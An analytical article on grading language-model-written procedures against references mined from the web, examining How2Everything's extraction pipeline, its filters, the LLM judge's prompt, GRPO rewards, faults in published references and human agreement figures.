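# Grading generated procedures against a mined reference, and what happens when the reference is wrong

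## What a reference procedure is and why graders use one

A procedure is an ordered list of steps for achieving a stated goal, such as a recipe, a repair guide or the instructions for contesting a parking fine. People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write procedures. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice.

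To find out whether a model's procedures work, or to train the model to write better ones, we need a way to grade them. One method is to store a procedure for each goal, called the reference procedure or reference, and have a second language model grade new procedures against it. Experts can write references by hand, but extracting them automatically from existing documents costs far less and covers many more goals. References extracted this way are called mined references, and *How2Everything* is a system that collects them from web pages. Web pages contain mistakes, and a mistake in a mined reference can affect every grade that depends on it. How much harm this does depends on how the grader uses the reference and why it needs one.

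### Executable and descriptive procedures

Some procedures need no comparison text because a computer can run them and check the result. Chang and colleagues call these executable. Examples include programs and lists of chores for a simulated household. Terminal-Bench, which tests models that operate a computer by typed commands, has the usual setup. Each of its 89 tasks consists of an instruction, a sealed copy of a computer system, a set of automatic checks and one worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The checks decide the grade. Nobody compares the model's commands with the worked solution, which only demonstrates one valid approach.

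Running a reference can also reveal that it is bad. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) started from 80,870 public recordings of people working at a terminal and kept 9,492 after a first screening. A language model inferred the goal of each recording and extracted a clean script of commands, in effect a mined reference. An automated agent then tried to rebuild the original system and replay the script, and succeeded for 5,035. The checks for each task then had to pass when the whole script ran, fail when nothing ran, and detect versions of the script with parts missing. Only 1,530 tasks remained, about 16% of the scripts extracted. Many of the lost scripts may have been sound, since some relied on resources that were no longer reachable and others exhausted the computing budget. But every script that entered the test had worked at least once. Because the checks look only at the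 final state of the system, models could use different commands to reach it. The median overlap between their commands and those in the original recordings was 21.4%.

One goal in *How2Everything* is selling your share of a jointly owned apartment. In the reference procedure, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case one of them wants to buy, and only then sells to an outsider. Testing a procedure like this by execution would mean carrying out a real sale, which would take at least a month. Chang and colleagues call such procedures descriptive because a model can write the steps but cannot carry them out. A version that omits the 30-day wait reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. Recipes are easier to test, but nobody will cook several thousand dishes each time a developer wants to compare two models. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation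 to Structured Criteria* (2026), the vast majority of real-world tasks cannot be checked by a program.

### Older ways of grading

An invented example shows what graders did before language models could help them. The goal is to remove limescale from a kettle. A candidate is a model-generated procedure to be graded.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Fill the kettle with equal parts vinegar and water. | Boil it and wait twenty minutes. | Empty the kettle and rinse it twice. |
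| Candidate A | Half-fill with water, then top up using white vinegar. | Switch on; leave the hot liquid for half an hour. | Pour everything out, then flush several times. |
| Candidate B | Fill the kettle with equal parts milk and water. | Boil it and wait twenty minutes. | Empty the kettle and rinse it twice. |

Candidate A works. Candidate B leaves the limescale where it was and makes the kettle smell.

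The easiest way to grade the candidates is to count the words they share with the reference. BLEU, a score from machine translation, takes the share of a candidate's words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines these shares by a geometric mean and penalises candidates that are too short. Candidate A shares four of its 26 words with the reference but no pair of neighbouring words, so it scores 0. Candidate B differs from the reference by one word out of 22 and scores about 0.85 out of 1 when runs are counted within each step.

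The example is contrived, but real data show the same thing. In *PlaSma*, Brahman, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) trained small models to write plans for everyday goals and had crowdworkers rate plans for 250 of those goals on a five-point scale. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings of overall quality was only 0.056. GPT-3 Davinci, a large model used without examples, had the lowest BLEU score of all the systems compared (5.0 out of 100) but a human rating of 4.84. The smallest of the newly trained models had a BLEU score of 13.0 but a rating of 3.17. *PlaSma* attributes this to the fact that a goal may have many equally valid plans, of which the reference is only one.

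Lyu, Zhang and Callison-Burch (2021), in *Goal-Oriented Script Construction*, had met the problem two years earlier with wikiHow how-to articles in 18 languages. They used BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, so it can credit a synonym. But BERTScore still depends on matching each word to a counterpart, and a sound procedure may contain steps that the reference lacks. It also doesn't measure whether the steps are in the right order, which is a serious gap when grading procedures.

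Perplexity is another score that is easy to compute. It measures how probable the model finds the reference, word by word, and ignores what the model itself writes. A model that gives each word of the reference a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. A model inclined to write Candidate A could score poorly because it would have chosen other words than "equal parts". Perplexity also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the instructions. Lyu and colleagues measured 17 for English and 73,952 for Japanese, and across their languages perplexity fell steeply as the number of available articles rose (a rank correlation of −0.856). Chang and colleagues later ranked successive training snapshots of five models, first by perplexity and then by the grades a language model gave to the procedures themselves. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.967 for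 the smallest model and 0.233 for one of the largest. Perplexity may therefore serve as a rough guide in some training runs, but graders cannot tell in advance which ones.

A human reader sees at once that milk is no use against limescale, so both of the older studies relied on human judgment. Lyu and colleagues had annotators delete bad steps and move misplaced ones, then measured how much of each procedure remained. They could recruit only one annotator per language, and they described crowdsourced review as costly and hard to standardize. Human review is still expensive. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three people's labels on 200 procedures, or $18 per procedure. Grading 7,000 procedures with the language model GPT-5 cost them about $15 in all.

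### The judge, and what a reference adds

A language model that grades candidates is called a judge. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides judging into two forms, with a reference and without. A judge without a reference must rely on its training, and it grades badly on subjects its training barely covered. A reference can supply missing facts, such as the 30-day rule, which a judge would otherwise need from training to mark down a candidate that omits the wait.

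Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured how much a reference helps a judge. Eleven model judges chose the better of two answers on five datasets where people had already made the same choice. The judges agreed with people 72.3% of the time with an ordinary prompt and no reference. Agreement rose to only 74.0% when the prompt included a reference with little guidance on using it, and to 79.1% when it gave explicit instructions. The tasks were general instruction-following and summarization, not procedures, and for most of them a model stronger than any of the judges had written the references. The result therefore shows what a good reference can do for a weaker judge, but not what happens when the reference is bad. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of how to grade short answers, found that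 judges with only a reference inherit its gaps, while judges without one tend to give credit for wrong answers.

How they inherit them depends on the reference's role. Suppose a third candidate for the kettle replaces the vinegar with citric acid, which also works.

The strictest way to use a reference is as an answer key. The grader gives credit only if the candidate's answer equals the stored one, so if the key is "vinegar", "citric acid" is wrong. This suits mathematics, where a problem often has a single final result. DeepSeek-AI trained the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) partly this way, using a simple program to compare final answers.

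A reference can instead serve as an anchor, a fixed point of comparison that need not be the only right answer. The judge notes where the candidate departs from the reference and then decides whether the departure matters. Chang and colleagues use their references this way, and their judge looks for departures serious enough to defeat the goal. Law examiners do something similar. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, examination law accepts that a good answer may differ from the reference and requires the examiner to justify the grade. With an anchor, a procedure that uses citric acid can pass, provided the judge knows that citric acid dissolves limescale. The judge therefore has to do some of the work that the reference was meant to do. In practice, it is also hard to keep a reference in this role. The best prompt in the experiments of Shi and colleagues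 told judges to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which makes the reference somewhat more like an answer key.

The last use of a reference is to produce a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a question with its reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 weighted criteria. In one version, a judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all of them. The judge doesn't need to see the reference. Whether citric acid passes then depends on how a person or model worded the criterion, since it satisfies "uses an acid" but not "uses vinegar".

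Checklists seem to be a good use of a reference. In a test on medical questions, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on each kind of grade. The model scored 31.7% when trained on a judge's direct comparison with the reference, 35.9% with checklists written from the reference, and 32.0% with checklists written without it. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the checklist writer had no reference, and the researchers note that a checklist's quality depends on the quality of the reference behind it. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) combines two roles, using its references as answer keys where a program can check the result and as sources of yes-or-no criteria elsewhere.

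### Two places where a grade can go wrong

A false pass is an unsound candidate graded as sound, and a false fail is a sound candidate graded as unsound. Either can come from a reference error, which is a fault in the reference, or a judge error, which is a wrong comparison with a sound reference. If the kettle reference omitted the rinse, a candidate without a rinse might pass, and if it specified milk, a candidate with vinegar might fail. The judge makes a judge error if it rejects Candidate A because it has half an hour where the reference has twenty minutes.

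The usual way to test a judge reveals only one of these. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports such a test on legal questions, each with an official answer as its reference. The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers, with 10.8% false fails and 0.9% false passes. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed about 3% of those that people rejected. These figures measure judge error, but they are no evidence that the official answers were right. The raters worked from the same official answers as the judge, so if one had been mistaken, judge and raters could have agreed on the wrong grade and the test would have recorded a success.

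Adding more judges would not help much either. Averaging over several judges reduces the errors each makes independently, but, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out, it cannot remove an error they share. Judges that all read the same faulty reference are likely to share its error.

### From a grade to a reward

A wrong grade misleads whoever reads the score. If the grade is used in training, it also affects how the model changes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Over many thousands of repetitions, this moves the model towards whatever earns reward.

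A reward means little by itself. A pass is unremarkable on an easy goal and informative on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by having the model answer the same prompt several times and comparing the answers with one another. Each sampled answer is a rollout. The comparison yields the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

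Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, r_i is the reward of rollout i, and A_i is its advantage. The mean is the group's average reward, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Say a model writes four procedures for the kettle, and a judge gives 1 to the first and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The first procedure has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Had all four passed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero, so the comparison would teach the model nothing. (The formula would then divide zero by zero. To avoid this, implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.)

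Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of making advantages large in groups where nearly all rollouts pass or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. In a group of sixteen, the size *DeepSeek-R1* used, a lone pass has an advantage of about 3.9, whereas if eight rollouts pass, each has an advantage of 1. The basic version of GRPO also gives every word of a rollout the same advantage, so good and bad steps in one procedure become more or less likely together. The formula uses only rewards, so a procedure that passes because the reference lacks a step is reinforced as strongly as one that passes because it works.

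## A working system: collecting procedures from the web and filtering them

Grading or rewarding procedures on a large scale takes thousands of references, and the bad ones have to be filtered out. How2Mine, the part of How2Everything that collects references, uses GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, for nearly all of this work. It turns web pages into records, each with a topic, a goal, a list of resources and a reference procedure. Chu and colleagues could discard a terminal script when it failed to run, but How2Mine's procedures are descriptive and can't be tested that way, so the filtering depends on how well GPT-4.1 reads.

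A mined reference can be wrong because the web page had a wrong procedure or because the pipeline introduced an error into a correct one. Both can happen in How2Mine, which changes the text of a procedure at least twice before it becomes a reference.

### From web pages to lists of steps

Chang and colleagues began with DCLM, a public collection of web text for training language models. A classifier called WebOrganizer labels pages by format and topic, and the researchers kept only those labeled "Tutorial & How-to Guide". They then sampled 70,000 pages from each of 14 topics, such as food and dining, crime and law, and transportation, for a total of 980,000.

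The system uses tutorials because they are a more efficient source of procedures. In a separate trial of several formats, 24.46% of tutorial pages produced a procedure that passed the main filter, compared with 17.67% of question-and-answer pages and 14.26% of personal blogs.

The procedures in the final collection came from 189,000 web domains, with fewer than two per domain on average. Instructables, a site where hobbyists post their projects, is the largest source in the published lists, but it supplied only about 1% of the total, and wikiHow supplied less. So no single publisher's editing standards apply to much of the collection, and the sites vary a good deal. For example, the leading sources for the religion topic include the website of the Latter-day Saints (610 procedures) and spellsofmagic.com (117).

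GPT-4.1 first checks whether each page contains a process of at least three steps in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If so, it writes one goal and one ordered list of steps. Each step must be a single concrete action, and the instructions state that the steps may therefore differ from the page's own. In the trial, GPT-4.1 found a procedure on 86.87% of tutorial pages.

An ordinary program then applies two quick tests. It discards procedures with fewer than 5 steps or more than 15, to avoid trivial and overly complex ones. (The three-step kettle reference in the previous section would be discarded.) It also discards procedures that repeat themselves. To find these, it ignores capitals and punctuation, lists every run of two, three and four neighbouring words, and counts the runs that have already appeared in the procedure. It rejects the procedure if repeats make up at least 40%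 of the two-word runs, 35% of the three-word runs or 30% of the four-word runs. This mostly catches extractions in which the model got stuck and wrote nearly the same step again and again, and doesn't check whether the steps make sense.

After these tests, 70.46% of the trial's tutorial pages still had a procedure.

### The six exclusion categories

GPT-4.1 is also the main filter. It receives the goal and the steps, but not the page they came from, and removes the procedure if it fully matches any of six categories. Chang and colleagues drew up the categories over several rounds of reading the data.

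| Category | An example from the instructions to GPT-4.1 | Why the category is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | Making a pivot table in Microsoft Excel | Correctness depends on one product, person or organization, and may change with time. |
| Pure mathematics | Solving 2x + 5 = 15 | Checking the answer is a better test than reading the steps. |
| User interface | Clicking "Next" and logging in | A grader cannot see the screen, and menus change. |
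| Open-ended creation | Writing a poem about autumn | Many results are valid, and taste decides between them. |
| Non-sequential process | Donating clothes, selling gadgets, sorting papers | The steps work in almost any order, so there is no sequence to grade. |
| Unreasonable procedure | None | A bad reference adds noise to evaluation and training. |

This filter removed far more than any other stage of the trial. It cut the share of pages with a surviving procedure from 70.46% to 24.46%, rejecting about two thirds of what reached it. Only one of its rejection categories, "unreasonable procedure", concerns whether the steps work. Correct instructions for a pivot table, for example, may be rejected because they are hard to grade. The paper doesn't break down the rejections by category, so the high rejection rate is no evidence that the filter caught many bad references.

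A procedure is defined as unreasonable if its steps cannot plausibly achieve the goal because some of them are "logically impossible, irrelevant, contradictory, or omit critical actions". In an invented procedure for descaling an electric kettle, boiling the kettle while it is unplugged would be impossible, emptying it and then leaving the vinegar in it for twenty minutes would be contradictory, and polishing the outside would be irrelevant. A list that never mentions an acid or a descaler would omit the critical action.

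Missing actions are harder for GPT-4.1 to find than contradictions. It can detect a contradiction by comparing two steps, but detecting a missing action requires knowledge of what belongs there. If the web page on the apartment sale had left out the 30-day wait, GPT-4.1 could have flagged the omission only by drawing on knowledge of the law in the relevant country. Co-owners' rights differ between countries, and the goal doesn't name one.

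The wording also favours keeping a procedure. To reject one, it has to be implausible that the steps work, and the category has to apply fully. Outdated advice can therefore pass, as can methods that work half the time or carry an unnecessary risk. The filter is useful for removing absurd procedures, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest are sound.

GPT-4.1 also had to identify absurd procedures without any examples, though its instructions contain three for each of the other categories. Chang and colleagues give an example in their appendix, "How to fail an exam", which they call nonsensical. It fits the definition badly because the goal is odd, but skipping revision and handing in a blank paper would achieve it very well.

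Their argument for the category is that the judge uses the reference as an anchor, so an unreasonable reference would directly add noise to both evaluation and training. This is sensible as far as it goes, since a faulty reference can cause both false passes and false fails.

But the paper only argues this and reports no run without the filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter helps. Models trained in the project improved by more than 10 points on its benchmark, but all of them learned from filtered references. Without the filter, they might have gained nearly as much or much less.

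### Rewriting the goal to fit the steps

GPT-4.1 next rewrites each surviving procedure. In the abstract of the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Chang and colleagues describe How2Mine as a pipeline that "extracts and rewrites" procedures, and the rewriting is extensive. The model must:

- delete opening steps that only gather materials;
- choose one branch wherever the procedure offers options or conditions;
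- turn prohibitions into positive actions, or delete them;
- remove everything that isn't necessary for the goal;
- put one major action in each step;
- merge runs of very small steps;
- reword the goal so that the steps are the only valid and sufficient way to achieve it.

The last rule makes grading easier. If the goal "remove limescale from a kettle" becomes "remove limescale from a kettle using white vinegar", the judge no longer has to determine whether citric acid works, because a candidate that uses it does not meet the goal.

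A separate request then lists every tool, ingredient, place or other outside resource that the steps mention. Models that later take the test receive this list along with the goal and the required number of steps, which narrows their choices further. Chang and colleagues supply the resources and step count to make models easier to compare, but acknowledge that doing so may not reflect real use. This also moves the reference some way from an anchor towards an answer key, because a candidate has fewer ways to differ from it and still be right.

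The same rules can introduce errors into a correct reference. Suppose a repair guide gives one instruction for a stuck valve and another for a valve that turns freely. The rewritten version must choose one, and if GPT-4.1 doesn't state that choice in the goal, the reference will be wrong for the other kind of valve. Warnings can also be lost. "Never mix bleach with vinegar" is hard to rephrase as something to do, so GPT-4.1 will probably delete it, and a candidate that mixes the two will then contradict nothing in the reference.

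Rewording the goal can make a flawed procedure adequate or hide its flaw. If a page on descaling a kettle leaves out the rinse, GPT-4.1 could narrow the goal to loosening the limescale, which the steps would achieve. It could also write the goal as getting the kettle ready for use, which the steps would not achieve.

A bad reference can affect the question as well as the grade, because its errors can carry over into the resource list. If a page recommends milk for limescale, milk goes on the list, and even a model that would otherwise have avoided milk has to write a procedure that uses it.

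Chang and colleagues do not measure how often any of this happens. The nearest human check of similar editing is in *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026). People judged 81.5% of GPT-4.1's edited step lists correct, but they checked the editing, not whether the steps reached the goal.

One published reference, for copying and repairing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), has four steps, although the minimum is five. The program counts steps before GPT-4.1 rewrites the procedure, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 merged or deleted some. One of the four steps contains an entire heating programme, with a loop of three stages to repeat 12 to 20 times. The reference also names branded products such as Quantifluor, which the named-entity category should have excluded.

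Finally, GPT-4.1 answers four yes-or-no questions about each record: whether the steps correctly achieve the goal, whether they form a single sequence without branches, whether they are free of specific people, products and websites, and whether the goal, resources and steps together leave largely one way to proceed. It must give a one-sentence reason for each "no." This is the only check after the rewriting, and GPT-4.1 again works without the original page, so it has to notice any missing step from the record alone. The plasmid reference evidently passed this check even though it contains brand names.

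### Output, cost and two figures that don't fit

The run produced 351,162 procedures. Chang and colleagues set aside 500 from each topic as a test set of 7,000, called How2Bench, and kept the rest for training as How2Train. They put the cost at $5,717, or about 1.6 cents per procedure.

They also report that the run took 252,000 requests to GPT-4.1, which is hard to reconcile with the method. Extraction alone means reading 980,000 pages, and every procedure that gets through needs further requests for filtering, rewriting, listing resources and the final check. Perhaps each request covered several pages, or perhaps the figure describes only part of the run, in which case the true cost per procedure would be higher. Chang and colleagues repeat the number of requests and the cost in Ai2's announcement of the project, without further detail.

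The yields don't match either. The full run produced 351,162 procedures from 980,000 pages, a yield of 35.8%. In the trial on different formats, only 24.46% of tutorial pages still had a procedure after the main filter, and that was before the final check. At that rate, the full run would have produced at most about 240,000 procedures.

Extracting several procedures per page would explain the surplus, but the published extraction instructions allow only one. The trial used 140,000 tutorial pages, so it may have drawn a different sample or used a stricter version of the filter. Chang and colleagues repeat the totals in their code repository's README but don't give yields by stage.

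The discrepancy means that the references people now use may have passed a more lenient filter than the appendix suggests. If the earlier stages of the full run worked as they did in the trial, about 690,000 procedures reached the main filter and at least 351,162 passed. The filter would then have rejected no more than half of them, compared with two thirds in the trial.

### The 96.6% check

Chang and colleagues checked the quality of the result once, by having GPT-4.1 judge whether each of the 7,000 references in How2Bench reasonably achieves its goal. GPT-4.1 accepted 96.6% and rejected about 238. The paper does not mention removing the rejected references.

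This check cannot establish an error rate of 3.4%, because GPT-4.1 had also extracted, filtered and rewritten the procedures it approved. If GPT-4.1 is wrong about some point of wiring or tenancy law, it will have kept references that contain the same error and will accept them again, so they will be counted in the 96.6%.

GPT-4.1 had already checked whether each procedure's steps correctly achieve the goal, in order to discard those that don't. When asked much the same question again, it rejected 238 procedures, about one in thirty. Some of these references are presumably bad ones that the first check missed, and others may be sound ones that it rejected by mistake. Either way, its verdict on a given procedure is not entirely stable, and this alone could produce a few hundred rejections.

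A better estimate would need relevant experts, or at least a model that had played no part in building the collection. Chang and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. They acknowledge that some references can still contain errors, which may affect the scores, and say they don't treat the reference as a perfect solution.

### Faults in the published references

The paper prints one complete record for each of the 14 topics. These records are illustrations and there are only 14, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. But they show what the system produces, and several have faults that a careful reader can find without special knowledge.

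The procedure for maintaining a pedestrian turnstile, for example, has ten steps. The first two are to cut off the power and open the cover. None of the other eight closes the cover or restores the power, so anyone who followed the list exactly would leave the turnstile open and without power. The order is also doubtful, because the procedure applies antirust oil to the casing before painting over the scratches, and paint sticks badly to oil. Another step is to adjust a spring "after 30,000 operations", which is a service interval and not something to do in a single visit.

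The missing power step probably has little effect on grades. A judge is unlikely to object to a candidate that adds the useful step of switching the gate back on. The more likely mistake is wrongly passing a candidate that leaves the gate off.

The waterproofing reference is worse. Its goal is to install a waterproofing system for spaces below ground. The steps, in short, are to specify suitable waterproofing, make sure that the membrane bonds to the structure, specify a system that covers floors and walls, confirm that the installers have training, and have the manufacturer review the soil report. None of these steps involves installing the system, and they read like advice for architects that GPT-4.1 has numbered. Most of them could go in any order, but the soil review clearly belongs before the choice of membrane, because the soil report is used to determine which membrane is compatible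 with the site. The reference puts it last.

This procedure passed, although it seems to fall under two of the six categories, non-sequential and unreasonable, and to fail two of the four final questions. It could also produce false fails. A candidate that digs out the wall, cleans it, applies a membrane and refills the trench would come much closer to the stated goal but share almost nothing with the reference.

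A health example has a milder version of the same problem. Its steps for preventing leg ulcers are to wear compression stockings, exercise, apply lotion, check for sores and treat them with antiseptic. The last two belong in that order, but exercise could go anywhere, much like the steps in the examples of non-sequential processes in GPT-4.1's instructions.

The astrology reference raises a different difficulty. A natal chart maps the sky at the moment of a person's birth, and decanates divide each sign of the zodiac into thirds. The goal is to analyse how the decanates influence a chart's main theme. The reader looks up the decanates of five key points, including the Sun and the Moon, finds which third contains most of them, and matches that third to one of three "Areas of Consciousness": Personal, Relating or Universal.

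Unlike the waterproofing list, this is a real sequence that a person could carry out. Its one gap unrelated to astrology is that the steps include no rule for a tie, such as when five points split two, two and one.

The larger problem is that no observation would show whether a chart's theme had been analysed correctly, whereas a descaled kettle is visibly clean. So the filter's test, whether the steps can plausibly achieve the goal, has no clear answer here. A judge can only check whether a candidate follows the same convention as the original page, and the goal does not explain that convention.

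Conventions are not always a problem. Another of the 14 references explains how to turn a simple sentence into one such as "It was Anna who called". This also depends on convention, but any fluent English speaker can tell whether the new sentence is right.

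## How the judge uses the reference, and how often people agree with it

How2Score, the grading part of How2Everything, uses a judge to compare each candidate with the reference for the same goal. The judge looks for critical failures, which are flaws severe enough to keep someone from reaching the goal or to make the steps unusable. The faults in the turnstile and waterproofing references can affect a grade only through this comparison, so their effect depends on how much the judge relies on the reference. Chang and colleagues regard their references as fallible but instruct the judge to treat them as correct.

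### How a comparison becomes a score

A model writes a candidate procedure from the goal, the resource list and the required number of steps. Each step is a short sentence with one main action. The judge then reads the goal, the reference and the candidate. The scoring formula also includes the resources, but the published judge prompt has no field for them, so the judge can only infer from the reference which tools the candidate should use.

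The prompt lists common forms of critical failure. The table applies them to an invented goal, removing limescale from a kettle with white vinegar.

| Form of failure | Example in a candidate |
|---|---|
| Contradicting the goal or the reference | Fill the kettle with milk. |
| Internal inconsistency | Empty the kettle, then boil the vinegar in it. |
| Incoherence | The steps are too jumbled to follow. |
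| Severe vagueness | Treat the kettle suitably for long enough. |
| Missing critical action | No step puts vinegar in the kettle. |
| Counterproductive extra action | Make tea before rinsing out the vinegar. |
| Redundant repetition | Two steps give the same instruction to boil the vinegar. |

The judge should accept differences in wording, emphasis or level of detail, changes of order that don't affect the result, and harmless additions such as storing leftovers. It should also accept an omission if another step implies the missing action. In one of the prompt's examples, a candidate for packing a parcel never removes the old labels from the box, which is acceptable because the box may be new.

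The judge explains its reasoning, lists every critical failure it finds and links each one to the relevant steps. An empty list gives the candidate the label "no_failure", and anything else gives it "has_failure". The score is the share of candidates with no failure:

Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[J(g, R, S*, Ŝ) = no_failure]

D is the set of test items and |D| is the number of items. For each item, g is the goal, R the resources, S* the reference and Ŝ the candidate. J is the judge's label, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the label is "no_failure" and 0 otherwise. If 3,500 of the 7,000 candidates in How2Bench pass, the score is 50%. A candidate with one critical failure counts the same as one with five, which suits instructions that a single omission can ruin.

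### The missing 30-day wait

The judge used the reference as intended when it graded procedures for selling a share of an apartment. The reference for this goal includes a 30-day wait for the co-owners. Chang and colleagues published three models' attempts. In Claude Opus 4.5's version, the notary prepares the sale after the "statutory waiting period" has ended. GPT-5 has the seller sign the transfer once the co-owners have refused or their deadline has passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the seller notify the co-owners and keep the postal receipt, but then goes straight to the sale agreement. The judge passed the first two and failed the third.

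The judge listed two failures for Gemini's candidate, the missing wait and completing the transfer without making sure the wait was over. These are the same omission, but listing it twice doesn't affect a binary label.

Here the judge took the rule from the reference but applied it with some flexibility, since neither successful candidate mentions 30 days. Both would still be correct if the web page were wrong and the law required 60 days.

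An omission in the reference would be more serious. If the reference had left out the wait, the judge could have failed Gemini's candidate only by using its own knowledge of property law, which the prompt discourages.

### A fallible reference presented as certain

In the prompt, Chang and colleagues describe the reference as "guaranteed to achieve the goal" but say it may not be the only valid method. They tell the judge to base its decisions only on the goal and the reference, and to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible.

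A judge that relies on its own knowledge may fail a sound candidate because of a false belief, and judges with different beliefs will give different grades. These instructions make every judge defer to the reference, which should make grades more consistent but also makes errors in the reference harder to correct.

The judge can't follow the instructions completely, because recognizing a valid alternative often takes outside knowledge. In one variation the prompt lists as acceptable, a person meditates on a chair instead of sitting cross-legged as in the reference. According to the prompt, both positions are valid, a fact that appears in neither the goal nor the reference. The more strictly a judge avoids such knowledge, the more it treats the reference as the only correct answer.

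The prompt illustrates critical failures with six goals. Some of these examples are convincing, and others are more doubtful. In one convincing example, the candidate procedure for making a wooden toy is to cut the wood into equal pieces and then arrange them from largest to smallest. Anyone can see the contradiction without a reference.

One goal is to make red lentil dhal for eight people using an oven and a skillet. The reference soaks the lentils for 8 hours and then steams them with rice and spices. The candidate soaks them for 30 minutes and simmers them until soft. The prompt labels the shorter soak a critical failure.

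But red lentils don't need soaking. They are usually sold without their skins, often split, and soften in about 15 to 20 minutes of simmering. The long soak might matter for the reference's steaming method, but the candidate doesn't steam its lentils. The prompt's objection that the candidate never uses an oven is fairer, because the goal specifies one. The candidate may therefore deserve to fail, but the soaking objection teaches the judge to treat a different number as critical without checking whether the number matters.

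The head lice example is worse because the reference is questionable medical advice. In it, a person applies a mixture of tea tree oil and apple cider vinegar to washed hair, covers it for 15 minutes, rinses it out and combs the hair. Tea tree oil can kill lice in laboratory tests, but there is little good evidence that home-made mixtures work on people, and the oil can irritate the skin. Vinegar doesn't reliably kill lice. The reference also includes only one treatment, but standard treatments often need a second application because surviving eggs hatch after about a week.

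The candidate repeats the treatment over two weeks, so in this respect it is better than the reference. The prompt still marks it as having a critical failure because its last step tells the person to shampoo again, in almost the same words as an earlier step. An extra wash wouldn't stop the treatment from working and might help remove the oil, so this isn't a critical failure by the prompt's definition.

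Another example has the opposite problem. The goal is to photograph moving subjects in a camera's Shutter Priority Mode, where the photographer sets the shutter speed and the camera chooses the aperture. The candidate tells the photographer to select a wide aperture, which that mode doesn't allow. The reference uses similar words but recommends a lens with a wide aperture, which is sensible advice. The prompt presents the candidate as an acceptable simplification. A pass is defensible because the camera would probably choose a suitable aperture anyway, but the explanation doesn't mention the impossible step.

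These examples can't show how many real grades are wrong because of the prompt. Rahmani and colleagues also used almost the same prompt outside How2Bench, for StepEval, the judge in their StepBench test. They kept both the guarantee and the examples about lentils and lice.

### The human study

Chang and colleagues recruited annotators through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, to test whether people would reach the same verdicts as the judge. In pilots with 300 annotations, many people marked every departure from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures because the text read well.

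The researchers revised the training and added examples. The final version took annotators through five critical failures and six acceptable variations, and the website wouldn't accept an answer until 90 seconds had passed. After a short qualification test, the researchers chose the three people who best understood the task, and each labeled the same 200 candidates.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

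α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed among annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose annotators mark about half of all candidates as failing. Two people guessing at that rate would disagree half the time. If the annotators disagree on 20% of candidates, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.6.

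Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between annotators, was 0.273 in the early pilots and 0.593 in the final study. If about half the labels in each were failures, two annotators would have disagreed on about 36% of candidates in the pilots and 20% in the final study. Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.8 as the usual standard and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so even the final figure is low. The final study's annotators were also chosen for understanding the researchers' definition, and untrained readers would probably agree less.

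Agreement was much lower on where each candidate first went wrong, with an alpha of 0.307, so How2Score uses only the binary label. Chang and colleagues argue that near-perfect agreement is unrealistic when a goal has several valid procedures and nobody can run them. They wanted a measure stable enough to compare models and to serve as a training reward.

They then compared language models with the majority verdict of the three people. GPT-5 came closest, but it was too expensive for repeated use, so they trained a smaller model, How2Judge, to imitate it. They started from Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on about 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts on procedures by a range of models. They ran GPT-5 twice on each procedure and kept only the procedures that got the same label both times. This removes verdicts that change by chance, but not mistakes that GPT-5 makes consistently.

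Rahmani and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 StepBench procedures, three new annotators and their own distilled judge. The results were similar.

| | How2Score | StepEval |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.593 | 0.612 |
| One person's agreement with the other two | 84.7–88.5% | 87.2–90.5% |
| GPT-5's agreement with the majority | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| – where the majority found a failure | 83.7% | 87.1% |
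| – where the majority found none | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Distilled judge's agreement with the majority | 80.5% | 82.5% |
| – where the majority found a failure | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| – where the majority found none | 81.4% | 84.8% |

The How2Score percentages fit a set in which people failed 98 candidates and passed 102. If that was the split, GPT-5 passed 16 candidates that people failed and failed 18 that people passed, while How2Judge passed 20 that people failed and failed 19 that people passed. Neither judge is clearly too strict or too lenient by the annotators' standard.

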